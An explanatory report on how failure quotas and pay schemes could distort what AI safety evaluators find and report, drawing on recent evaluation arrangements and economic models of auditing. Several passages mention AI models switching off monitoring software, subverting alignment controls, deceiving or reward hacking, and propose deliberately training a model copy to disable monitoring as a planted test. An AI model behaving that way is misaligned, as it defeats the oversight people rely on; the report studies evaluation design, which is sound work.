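# How numeric quotas for discovered failures shape what AI safety evaluators find and report

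## What a failure quota is and how it could distort an evaluation

A failure quota is a minimum number of failures that an AI safety evaluator must find and report. The evaluator, which may be a person, an organisation or another AI system, tests AI models for behaviour that could cause harm. Under a quota, it might have to report 20 failures to a client by the end of the month. This could lead it to look for minor failures that are easy to produce, neglect rare and dangerous ones, and exaggerate its findings if it still has too few. Most of the evidence on whether this happens is indirect.

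### Who tests models and what they report

Developers test their own models and also bring in outsiders. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI sorted the outside work into three kinds: red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so as to learn its weaknesses; assessment by subject specialists, including government institutes; and independent research on better ways of testing.

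In the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators began working inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consultancy Accenture would red-team the developer's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, roughly how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended. A month later, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving close to employee-level access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. OpenAI followed in November with assessors from four organisations, on terms that researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought much too narrow. Governments also test models, and guidance for outside evaluators has come from the International Network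 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. Demand for evaluators will probably grow, since CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

A failure is an instance of a model doing something unsafe by the evaluator's criteria. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checks whether models help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people's beliefs, or cause trouble when they carry out long sequences of actions on their own. It is less clear what counts as a single failure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, pointed out at the 2024 workshop that AI systems are probabilistic, so the same request can produce a safe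 answer nine times and an unsafe one the tenth. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, noted that AI has no unified list of weaknesses like those used in software security. If a model gives the same dangerous instructions in English and in French, evaluators have no standard way to decide whether to count one failure or two.

An evaluator makes several choices before a failure becomes a finding, which is one reported failure counted as a unit. The evaluator decides where to look, writes prompts or builds a simulated workplace for the model to act in, and runs the model. The evaluator then judges whether the output counts as a failure, whether it recurs often enough to matter, whether it is new or a variant of something already on file, and how severe it is (how much harm it could do, as distinct from how often it occurs). Some evaluators limit their own discretion by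 fixing some of these choices in advance. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, the rules of a programme that assesses clinical AI, requires staff to lock the scenarios and the scoring criteria before they review any output. A red team can fix less in advance because it is searching for failures that nobody has yet described.

Clients often have a say in what an evaluator finally publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A quota would also not have suited this assessment, because METR was judging how far AI speeds up a company's research, from evidence with several plausible readings, and that work doesn't produce separate findings to count. Quotas suit red-teaming,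 where an evaluator can list failures one by one, so a buyer who insists on a number may end up buying more red-teaming and less of other kinds of evaluation.

### Five arrangements that look alike

People use "paid to find failures" loosely, and it covers arrangements with quite different incentives. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Arrangement | AI example | Known use |
|---|---|---|
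| Failure quota: a minimum number of findings that an evaluator must deliver | A contract obliges a red team to deliver 20 failures in four weeks | No public AI evaluation contract with an explicit minimum has turned up |
| Count metric: a tally of findings that someone uses to judge or rank evaluators, with no fixed minimum | A contest ranks red-teamers by how many times each one broke a model | Red-teaming contests |
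| Bounty: a payment for each accepted finding | A developer pays outsiders for every new way past a model's safeguards | Software security, and more recently AI |
| Contingency fee: pay set as a share of the money or violations that an auditor uncovers | An auditor keeps a tenth of the fines that an AI company pays as a result of the audit | Established in auditing outside AI |
| Model-must-fail rule: a test item gets in only if the model fails it | A benchmark keeps only the questions that a leading model answered wrongly | Some builders of AI benchmarks |

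Under a quota of 20 failures, an evaluator who finds 19 has broken the contract, and a twenty-first finding earns nothing. With a count metric, by contrast, each additional finding helps a little. Under a bounty, the payer accepts or rejects each submission and can set the price by severity, so one grave failure can be worth more than many small ones. A bounty hunter who finds nothing goes unpaid but breaks no agreement. At a 2024 workshop, Stanford HAI listed bounties among the things that software security had and general-purpose AI still lacked, but Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, told the same workshop that its programmes had already made AI models safer.

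A contingency fee based on money rewards larger findings, so an auditor has less reason to pursue trivial ones and more reason to exaggerate. A fee based on the number of violations works much like a bounty. The model-must-fail rule need not involve pay. It keeps only test items the model got wrong, so the share of failures among those items cannot show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

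A manager who expects this quarter's red team to match last quarter's 40 findings has set something close to a quota, but it is unwritten, so a search of contracts would not reveal it. For an AI evaluator, the quota may be an instruction in the prompt, such as "return at least ten flaws."

### Diversion and padding

A quota could distort an evaluation in two ways. The first is *diversion*, where evaluators shift effort from severe, hard-to-find failures to minor, easy ones, which changes what they find. The second is *padding*, where they raise the count by splitting, repeating, inflating or inventing findings, which changes what they report.

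An invented case shows both. A company commissions 100 hours of red-teaming on an assistant that answers health questions and can also run the company's servers. The contract requires 15 findings. The evaluator knows from experience that wrapping a request in role-play will often get bad medical advice out of such a model, and that each finding takes about six hours, including the write-up. The evaluator would also like to know whether the assistant, left alone with the servers, ever switches off the monitoring software when it slows a task down. Building a realistic simulation to test this would take 60 hours, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of finding anything. The remaining 40 hours would be enough for six easy findings, so the total could not exceed seven. Fifteen easy findings would take only 90 hours. To meet the quota, the evaluator drops the server test on the first day, which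 is an example of diversion.

Easy failures then run out sooner than planned, and the evaluator has 12 findings with little time left. In one, the assistant tells a user posing as a nurse the wrong dose of a heart drug. The evaluator repeats the request as a doctor, a pharmacist and a paramedic, and gets the same wrong dose each time. The evaluator records these as three separate findings, a mild form of padding that brings the count to 15.

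Every line of the finished report describes something the assistant really did, but the client would be told of 15 failures when there were only 12, and would learn nothing about the servers. A back-check, in which someone independently repeats part of an evaluator's work to test its accuracy, would probably expose the padding, because the second tester would soon notice that four entries had the same cause. It would not expose the diversion, because the second tester would reproduce the bad medical advice and judge the work accurate. To see what was missing, the client would need a record of the tests that the evaluator considered and skipped.

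Applying either label takes judgment. Splitting can be fair, because a fix that works against someone posing as a nurse may not work against someone posing as a pharmacist, and a developer might want all four entries so long as the report groups them. Calling the dropped server test a loss also assumes that it mattered more than the medical failures. A minor error that reaches a million patients could do more harm than a severe one that no user triggers. The case is a distortion because the choice was made to meet the quota, when it should have been based on severity and likelihood.

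### Two adages

Critics of numerical targets usually cite one of two sayings. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In red-teaming, Goodhart's law would apply to the number of findings. If evaluators work equally hard and have no stake in that number, a model with more findings is probably less safe. Once their pay depends on the number, it starts to reflect the terms of their contract.

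The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in 1976. Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to manipulate it, and the more it will damage the very activity it is supposed to track. The indicator becomes less reliable, and the work it measures gets worse. Campbell gave the example of schooling. When test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop showing what pupils know and also spoil the teaching. Padding mostly does the first kind of harm. Diversion does both, since it changes the testing itself and leaves a count that no longer reflects what the client cares about.

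Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are good reasons to check whether a quota distorts an evaluation, but they are not evidence that a particular quota does. Goodhart was writing about central banking and Campbell about social programmes, and neither had data on people who test machines. Neither law specifies the size of the distortion, so a quota that makes evaluators miss one severe finding in a hundred fits them as well as one that makes evaluators miss half. People also tend to illustrate the laws with memorable cases of targets that went wrong, and seldom tell stories about targets that made people work harder and did no harm. Campbell also allowed that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching. By the same reasoning, a count of failures can be informative in one setting and worthless in another, so someone has to check its value in each setting.

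### Why a buyer might still want a quota

An evaluator with no failure quota might be paid a flat fee, regardless of what it finds, and give the client a report with two trivial findings. The model may be safe, or the evaluator may have tried a few stock prompts and stopped. The evaluator knows that the report would read the same in either case.

Evaluators have a further incentive to find little when the client is also the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments may help to confirm a company's safety claims, and a company that wants confirmation will not complain about a short list of failures. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report for fear that anything less than a glowing one will mean no job offer and no return invitation. The story is a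 criticism of AEF-1, a set of independence conditions from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 requires that the developer exercised no "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", which does not cover an evaluator's hope of future access. The story is invented, so it is not evidence about real evaluators, though auditors outside AI whose clients pay them do under-report.

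Most proposed remedies concern who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture and said when announcing the deal that pooled or government money would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would jointly finance. METR is funded by donations, although developers give it model access and tokens, the credit for running their models. Independent funding weakens an evaluator's motive to please a client but does little about idleness, because an independently funded evaluator can still stop early.

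A quota directly discourages idleness. It fits in one line of a contract, and a buyer with no technical staff can enforce it by counting findings. That would appeal strongly to a regulator that has to confirm that hundreds of mandatory audits involved real work. But a quota is a weaker defence than it looks against evaluators who flatter developers. An evaluator who wants to be invited back can meet the quota with 20 harmless findings and leave out the one the developer would have hated to read. The report then looks diligent, which hides the flattery the quota was supposed to prevent.

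An experiment could measure how often any of this happens. Researchers would give many evaluators the same model, with a few severe failures planted in it, randomly assign half of them a quota and the rest a flat fee, and compare what the two groups found and reported. We found no public experiment of this kind on AI evaluators. The case therefore rests on economic theory, experiments in which people or AI systems were rewarded for finding faults or told to find them, the records of bug bounties and red-teaming contests, and what auditors and inspectors did when their superiors judged them by counts. All of these differ from AI evaluation in important ways. For example, a bounty hunter can abandon a system that yields nothing and try another, while an evaluator under contract has to keep testing the model it was given.

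## What evaluation contracts and evaluators' own accounts show

The published terms of recent AI evaluations contain no failure quota. Clients ask evaluators for risk models, assessments, workshops and reports, all of which an evaluator could deliver without finding any failures. But the evidence is limited to one European tender and a handful of engagements at two American developers, and most of it comes from notices and announcements, which leave out much of what a contract contains.

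### The European Commission's tender

In 2025 the European Commission sought contractors to help its AI Office check whether general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total budget at €9,080,000. The Commission split the work into six lots that organisations could bid for separately, and SamuelK (2025) listed the value of each in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

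| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over autonomous or deceptive models | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Wider social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

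The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, gives the first five lots much the same tasks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to identify how a model could cause harm and set risk thresholds. They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, write a standard procedure and template for reporting risks, and brief the office on new models and incidents. They also run complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help.

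The notice puts no number on any of this. It calls for "multiple" workshops and "regular" briefings, and the scope of the tasks varies by lot. The detailed specifications, or later orders for particular pieces of work, could add figures. But a minimum number of workshops would be a quota on effort, which a contractor can always meet by holding more of them. No contractor can promise to find another failure in a model. A minimum number of test prompts would also be a quota on effort. A contractor who ran out of ideas before reaching 5,000 prompts might reword old ones, which would waste money and make the testing look broader than it was, but the quota would give them no reason to call a safe answer unsafe.

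If the Commission set a failure quota, it would most likely be for the on-demand red-teaming, because someone has to specify what each order should produce. An order could be for ten working attacks on a model or for ten days of attempts. An uplift study leaves much less room for a quota, because it compares people who had the model's help with people who did not.

The thresholds should also weaken the incentive to count failures. If the AI Office and a contractor agree in advance how much help with a pathogen would be too much, the contractor has to determine whether a model exceeds that threshold, and finding that it doesn't is an equally complete answer. But the contractor helps set the threshold, so some of an evaluator's usual discretion over the findings moves to an earlier stage.

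A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the lot on weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes a three-year programme with two partners and three subcontractors. Its list of tasks closely follows the Commission's and mentions no count of failures. The full budget would come to about €600,000 a year between the six organisations. FAR.AI will also red-team models as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

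Who wins such tenders may affect how buyers write them. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders, complained that AI tenders worth millions routinely go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but lack AI expertise. A buyer who doubts a contractor's expertise has more reason to require results that can be counted. The weapons lot went to specialists, so the AI Office has less need for such a crude check there.

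Padding would also be risky here. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability, and a developer facing such a request would probably check the contractor's evidence closely. Nobody has the same motive to expose diversion, since a developer is unlikely to complain that the contractor never ran the test most likely to embarrass it.

### Who pays the evaluators inside AI companies

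The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether to take the companies' money. METR accepts none and turns down donations even from employees of frontier AI companies, although it does use the companies' free tokens. Its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office on assessing loss of control.

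When Anthropic gave the nonprofit METR access in October 2026, it wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's position fits these conditions. METR has six employees in Anthropic's offices, and according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic does pay Accenture for its evaluation, but a consultancy of that size hardly depends on one client.

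The nonprofit lab Transluce has similar terms at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which the lab and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks clients should pay for evaluations and generally asks them for a fair market rate. It wants evaluation to grow into an industry like established ones. Its conflict-of-interest policy forbids work where "compensation is contingent upon the outcome", as well as miscellaneous grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. The policy appears to rule out paid failure quotas, such as a contract that withholds Apollo's fee until it has found 20 failures. It would not stop a client from paying several evaluators flat fees and rehiring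 whichever one found the most failures.

Goodfire, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, specialises in analysing what happens inside a model as it runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to monitor and debug training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A count of findings would be a natural measure of such work, since a client who wants problems to fix may well judge a debugger by how many it finds, but OpenAI's description of the work does not mention a count.

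Unpaid evaluators can still lose access or future work. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled its terms, and until then OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. If this affects Transluce's findings at all, it would probably make Transluce more cautious about embarrassing OpenAI, and would not lead it to collect trivial failures. Donations could have the opposite effect, because a nonprofit whose supporters worry about AI may gain more from one alarming result than from a reassuring report. That incentive does not reward a high count of failures either.

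### What the evaluators have to deliver

OpenAI describes its usual arrangement with outside labs as open-ended testing, in which each team uses its own methods to assess or make a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks. A lab could satisfy such a request by concluding that the model cannot yet do something dangerous.

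The newer projects have more specific briefs. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. According to the plan quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

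Testing a claim creates a very different incentive from filling a quota. One confirmed attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the claim that there had been none, and a fortieth would add little. Apollo therefore has good reason to spend weeks investigating one ambiguous but serious incident, which an evaluator under a quota would drop. Finding no attempts would also fully answer the question, but how convincing that answer is would depend on how good the search was.

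METR's work at OpenAI is closer to a search for failures. OpenAI has asked it to assess misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The brief covers "failures that our existing tests and monitors may have missed". METR sets its own priorities within that run, and the published brief sets no minimum number of failures to find. Still, a client who commissions a search for missed failures might be disappointed to receive none, and METR's staff would know that. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a further assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

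Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. A count of the flaws in these tests would mean little, because a single flaw could hide many failures. For example, a test for deception could miss many cases if it never puts a model in a situation where it would benefit from lying.

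The numbers in these plans measure time, staff and documents. Apollo has six people and four months to produce two reports, and Transluce has six weeks to produce one. These limits can also distort an evaluation. With only six weeks, Transluce may have to skip a slow test to save time, as an evaluator chasing a quota might. But it gains nothing by replacing that test with several easy ones, because nobody is counting the results.

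### What developers can keep out of the reports

Developers have more influence over what evaluators publish than over what they find. Two METR publications from the autumn of 2026 show that this influence is hard to judge from the written terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

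Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR's embedded team. Yet the company heavily redacted METR's later assessment of AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, probably because that assessment drew on much more sensitive material than the earlier review, which was light and based only on an internal report. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

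METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing, but only someone with access similar to METR's could check it.

OpenAI's terms restrict publication in other ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule on conversations favours findings recorded in logs or transcripts over an engineer's warning about something odd.

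Such warnings may be hard to get anyway. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they have learned informally. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

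Transluce faces a restriction that could matter more. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. If the internal model turned out to deceive its users and the released ones did not, the public report would leave out the worst finding. A count of the failures in that report would cover only models that OpenAI had chosen to release. Transluce will send a complete, unredacted version to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions.

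Assessors also face limits on when they can publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. The delay protects users when publication would show attackers how to exploit a weakness. But the public may first hear of a failure after OpenAI has fixed it, so a report needs to state which version of the model failed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, conflicts of interest and disputes.

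Some of these arrangements produce part of the record that a client would need to notice diversion. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess, and Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Both lists cover tests that the developer or the circumstances prevented. Diversion would occur when an evaluator chose not to run a test it could have run, and neither list would necessarily include such tests.

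Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1. The pilot may not be entirely free of the developer control that AEF-1 forbids, because OpenAI has to approve the Transluce staff who take part and may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is a reasonable precaution with people who will read the private reasoning of unreleased models, but it gives OpenAI a say in who evaluates it. A developer that withheld a fee until an evaluator met a failure quota would arguably breach AEF-1 by exercising financial control. A regulator that set the same quota would not breach it, because the clause covers only developers.

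### How much the missing quota shows

The evidence that there is no quota is fairly strong for METR and Transluce. Neither takes a fee from the developers it assesses, so a developer has no payment to withhold if there are too few findings. Apollo refuses outcome-based pay, which makes a paid quota unlikely there too. The evidence is weaker for Goodfire and Accenture because it rests on general descriptions of their work. The evidence for the European tender is stronger than for those two but weaker than for METR and Transluce. The Commission described the tasks in some detail and did not ask for a number of failures, but it has yet to specify much of the red-teaming it may order.

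These examples are not a good guide to the rest of the market. METR, Transluce and Apollo publish their terms partly because they want the public to trust their conclusions, and the developers that invite them in benefit from that trust. A commercial firm that sells attack prompts to a developer's safety team has no public audience, and its contracts are usually private. Explicit quotas, if they exist, are more likely to be in those contracts. Government contracts in Britain and the United States could also differ, since officials there have their own rules for specifying and checking what a contractor delivers.

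Developers could show whether their evaluation contracts contain failure quotas by publishing the clauses that list the evaluator's deliverables and state when the developer pays. This would reveal nothing sensitive about their models. It also would not show how a developer chooses whom to hire next time. An evaluator who expects that choice to depend on the number of findings has a reason to increase that number, even on a flat fee.

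## What economic theory predicts about paying for findings

Some jobs mix work that is easy to measure with work that is hard to measure. Economists predict that paying heavily for the measurable part of such a job will draw effort away from the rest, sometimes so much that a flat fee would be better. The same theory also gives conditions under which a quota makes sense.

### The multitask model

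*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Earlier economic models could not represent this objection because they assumed that a worker had only one task and could only do more or less of it.

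Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker, whom economists call the agent, two tasks. In red-teaming, task 1 could be a shallow search for minor failures and task 2 a deep search for severe ones. Effort on the two tasks costs the agent C in total and brings the employer, or principal, a benefit B. The principal cannot see the effort. It sees only a noisy measure of task 1, such as a count of findings, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of that measure. The agent does more of task 1 until a little more would cost as much as it pays. The principal anticipates this and picks the rate that leaves the two of them best off in total:

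α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ shows how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the count. Both make the best rate smaller, but neither changes its sign. The rate should therefore be zero or below whenever

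B₁ ≤ B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of deep search the agent gives up for each extra unit of shallow search. The principal should not pay for findings if the extra shallow search is worth no more than the deep search it displaces. A negative rate would charge the agent for every finding, but the agent could avoid the charge by not reporting findings, so in practice the best rate is zero, which is a flat fee.

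The effect of paying for minor findings depends on the sign of C₁₂. If shallow search makes deep search easier, C₁₂ is negative and the payment encourages both. This is plausible for the first few hours with an unfamiliar model, when an evaluator can use shallow search to learn where the model is weak, but much less plausible by the fortieth role-play prompt.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an agent who has one pool of time and finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Any pay for task 1 then leads the agent to spend every hour on it. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure the builder's speed but not their care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

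This result depends on the generous assumption that people do some work without being paid extra for it. The builder on a fixed wage, for example, puts in a reasonable day and divides the time as the owner asks. Without that assumption, a flat fee buys no work. The assumption seems fair for a nonprofit such as METR, whose staff presumably chose the work because they care about AI risk, but less safe for a contractor who doesn't care what the evaluation finds.

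The evidence in the 1991 paper is about how companies organise themselves. Electronics companies, for instance, tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but does not show how much quality falls when someone pays by the count. The paper also describes a case of padding, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to state tests to get a better performance rating.

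### An evaluator with 100 hours

Suppose an evaluator has 100 hours to test a model. Shallow search finds one minor failure every two hours. Deep search finds one severe failure per 200 hours on average. Severe failures turn up at random, so the chance of finding at least one in h hours of deep search is 1 − e^(−h/200). The evaluator is diligent and would spend all its time on deep search if left alone. The last column of the table assumes one severe finding is worth 1,000 minor ones to the buyer.

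| Quota | Hours of shallow search | Hours of deep search | Chance of at least one severe finding | Expected worth, in minor findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 39% | 500 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 33% | 410 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 26% | 320 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 18% | 230 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 140 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 50 |

A quota of 30 more than halves the chance of a severe finding, and a quota of 50 reduces it to zero, so the longest report is the least valuable. These figures slightly understate the harm the quota does. Finding thirty minor failures takes 60 hours on average but could easily take 70, and a cautious evaluator would find them before starting on anything else, so any delay would leave less time for the deep search.

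A moderate quota still does less damage than a payment for every minor finding. If every finding earned $100 regardless of severity, an evaluator who cared only about money would spend all 100 hours on shallow search and collect $5,000. Under a quota of 30, additional findings earn nothing, so the evaluator has no financial reason to spend the remaining 40 hours looking for minor ones.

The buyer could pay more for severe findings, as Google does with its tiered rewards for software bugs, but the gap has to be very large. At $100 per minor finding, shallow search earns $50 an hour. A severe finding takes 200 hours on average, so it has to pay $10,000, or 100 times as much, for deep search to earn the same. At 90 times, an evaluator who maximises expected pay would do no deep search. Even at 100 times, someone who spends the whole contract on deep search has a 61% chance of earning nothing,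 so an evaluator who needs a reliable income would want more. Each hour of deep search displaces an hour of shallow search here, so under Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition, the buyer should not pay for minor findings if a severe one is worth at least 100 of them to the buyer.

Now suppose the developer improves the model and minor failures become half as common. Each now takes four hours to find, so 30 findings would take 120 hours, and an evaluator who spends all 100 hours on shallow search will find about 25. Because the model is safer, an honest evaluator must either work 20 hours unpaid or admit that it has broken the contract. The only way to comply within the 100 hours is to pad the findings.

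Stricter rules against padding can reduce the chance of a severe finding if the quota stays the same. At the original failure rate and a quota of 30, an evaluator that can report each genuine failure as two findings without extra work needs only 15 genuine failures. Finding them takes 30 hours and leaves 70 for deep search, with a 30% chance of a severe finding. If the buyer begins to reject split entries but keeps the quota, the count becomes accurate and the chance drops back to 18%. A dishonest evaluator might spend the 30 hours saved by splitting on another client. But a buyer who tightens the rules on what counts as a finding should lower the quota at the same time, or the evaluator will have to divert more effort from deep search.

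### Rare failures and planted ones

Deep search costs more as severe failures become rarer. If a severe failure took 2,000 hours to find and a minor one took two, the severe one would have to pay 1,000 times as much to reward the search time equally. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for people who check an AI system's work. When the AI makes errors with probability p and the checker's pay rises in proportion to the accuracy of the final output, the minimum expected payment needed to keep the checker working grows at least as fast as 1/p. Cutting errors from one in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore multiplies that minimum by at least ten. More sophisticated payment formulas based on accuracy can slow this growth but cannot stop it.

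When errors are rare, a lazy checker who approves everything is nearly always right. An evaluator who reports "no severe failures found" without looking would also nearly always be right if severe failures were rare. The checkers in this model correct individual outputs, while evaluators search for failures that nobody has seen yet, but in both jobs the reward for looking depends on how often there is something to find.

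As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the principal plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay the checker a bonus for each planted error corrected. The checker's incentive to look then depends on the bonus and the share of planted errors, both of which the principal controls, rather than on how good the AI is. The scheme works only if checkers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones.

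Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, reached a similar conclusion about software bounties. Bounty hunters in their model decide whether a search is worth the effort without knowing whether the software contains any bugs. Planting a bug guarantees that there is a prize to find. One planted bug is enough, and it helps most when the company highly values finding real bugs, when real bugs probably exist, or when the budget is small.

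That result does not transfer directly to an evaluator who can choose between shallow and deep search. In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, anyone who searches at all has a chance of finding every bug, so whatever attracts more hunters also uncovers more real bugs. An easy planted failure in an AI model would attract only more shallow search. To encourage deep search, the buyer would have to plant a failure that only deep search can reveal, for example by training a copy of the model to switch off its monitoring software under rare conditions. This is expensive, and a failure built on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. But unlike random back-checks, planting also shows the buyer what an evaluator missed.

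### When developers adapt to their auditors

The evaluator in the 100-hour example searches a model that does not react, but over a longer period developers can respond to the quality of the people checking them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whoever is doing better. In the game, a government requires each of 50 AI companies to use one of 50 private auditors. The auditors first choose whether to be good or poor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses one unit of money on the work, while a poor auditor catches nobody and breaks even. The companies can tell good auditors from poor ones, but the government cannot.

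Each company then decides whether to be safe, to be unsafe, or to be safe only if its auditor is good. Skipping safety work lets a company develop faster and makes it more likely to win the market, but risks a disaster. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

The government can pay auditors in two ways. It can give them 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company, which the 2023 paper calls a bounty incentive. Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, the journal version of the paper, renames this an *adversarial incentive*. Or the government can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if it learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. This is a *vigilant incentive*. Putting the paper's main settings into its formulas gives these earnings for auditors:

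| What companies do | Good auditor, adversarial | Poor auditor, adversarial | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The most important case is adversarial incentives (bottom row). A good auditor deters companies from unsafe behavior, so it finds nothing and loses money. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and companies become unsafe again. The market still looks safe from outside because the worse audits uncover few violations.

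A good auditor loses 0.28 even when every company is unsafe. Raising the government's bounty to 2 units would turn that loss into a gain of 0.2, but it would leave the bottom row at −1, so good auditors would make money only until companies noticed them. Bova concludes that spending more on adversarial incentives does not reduce the risk.

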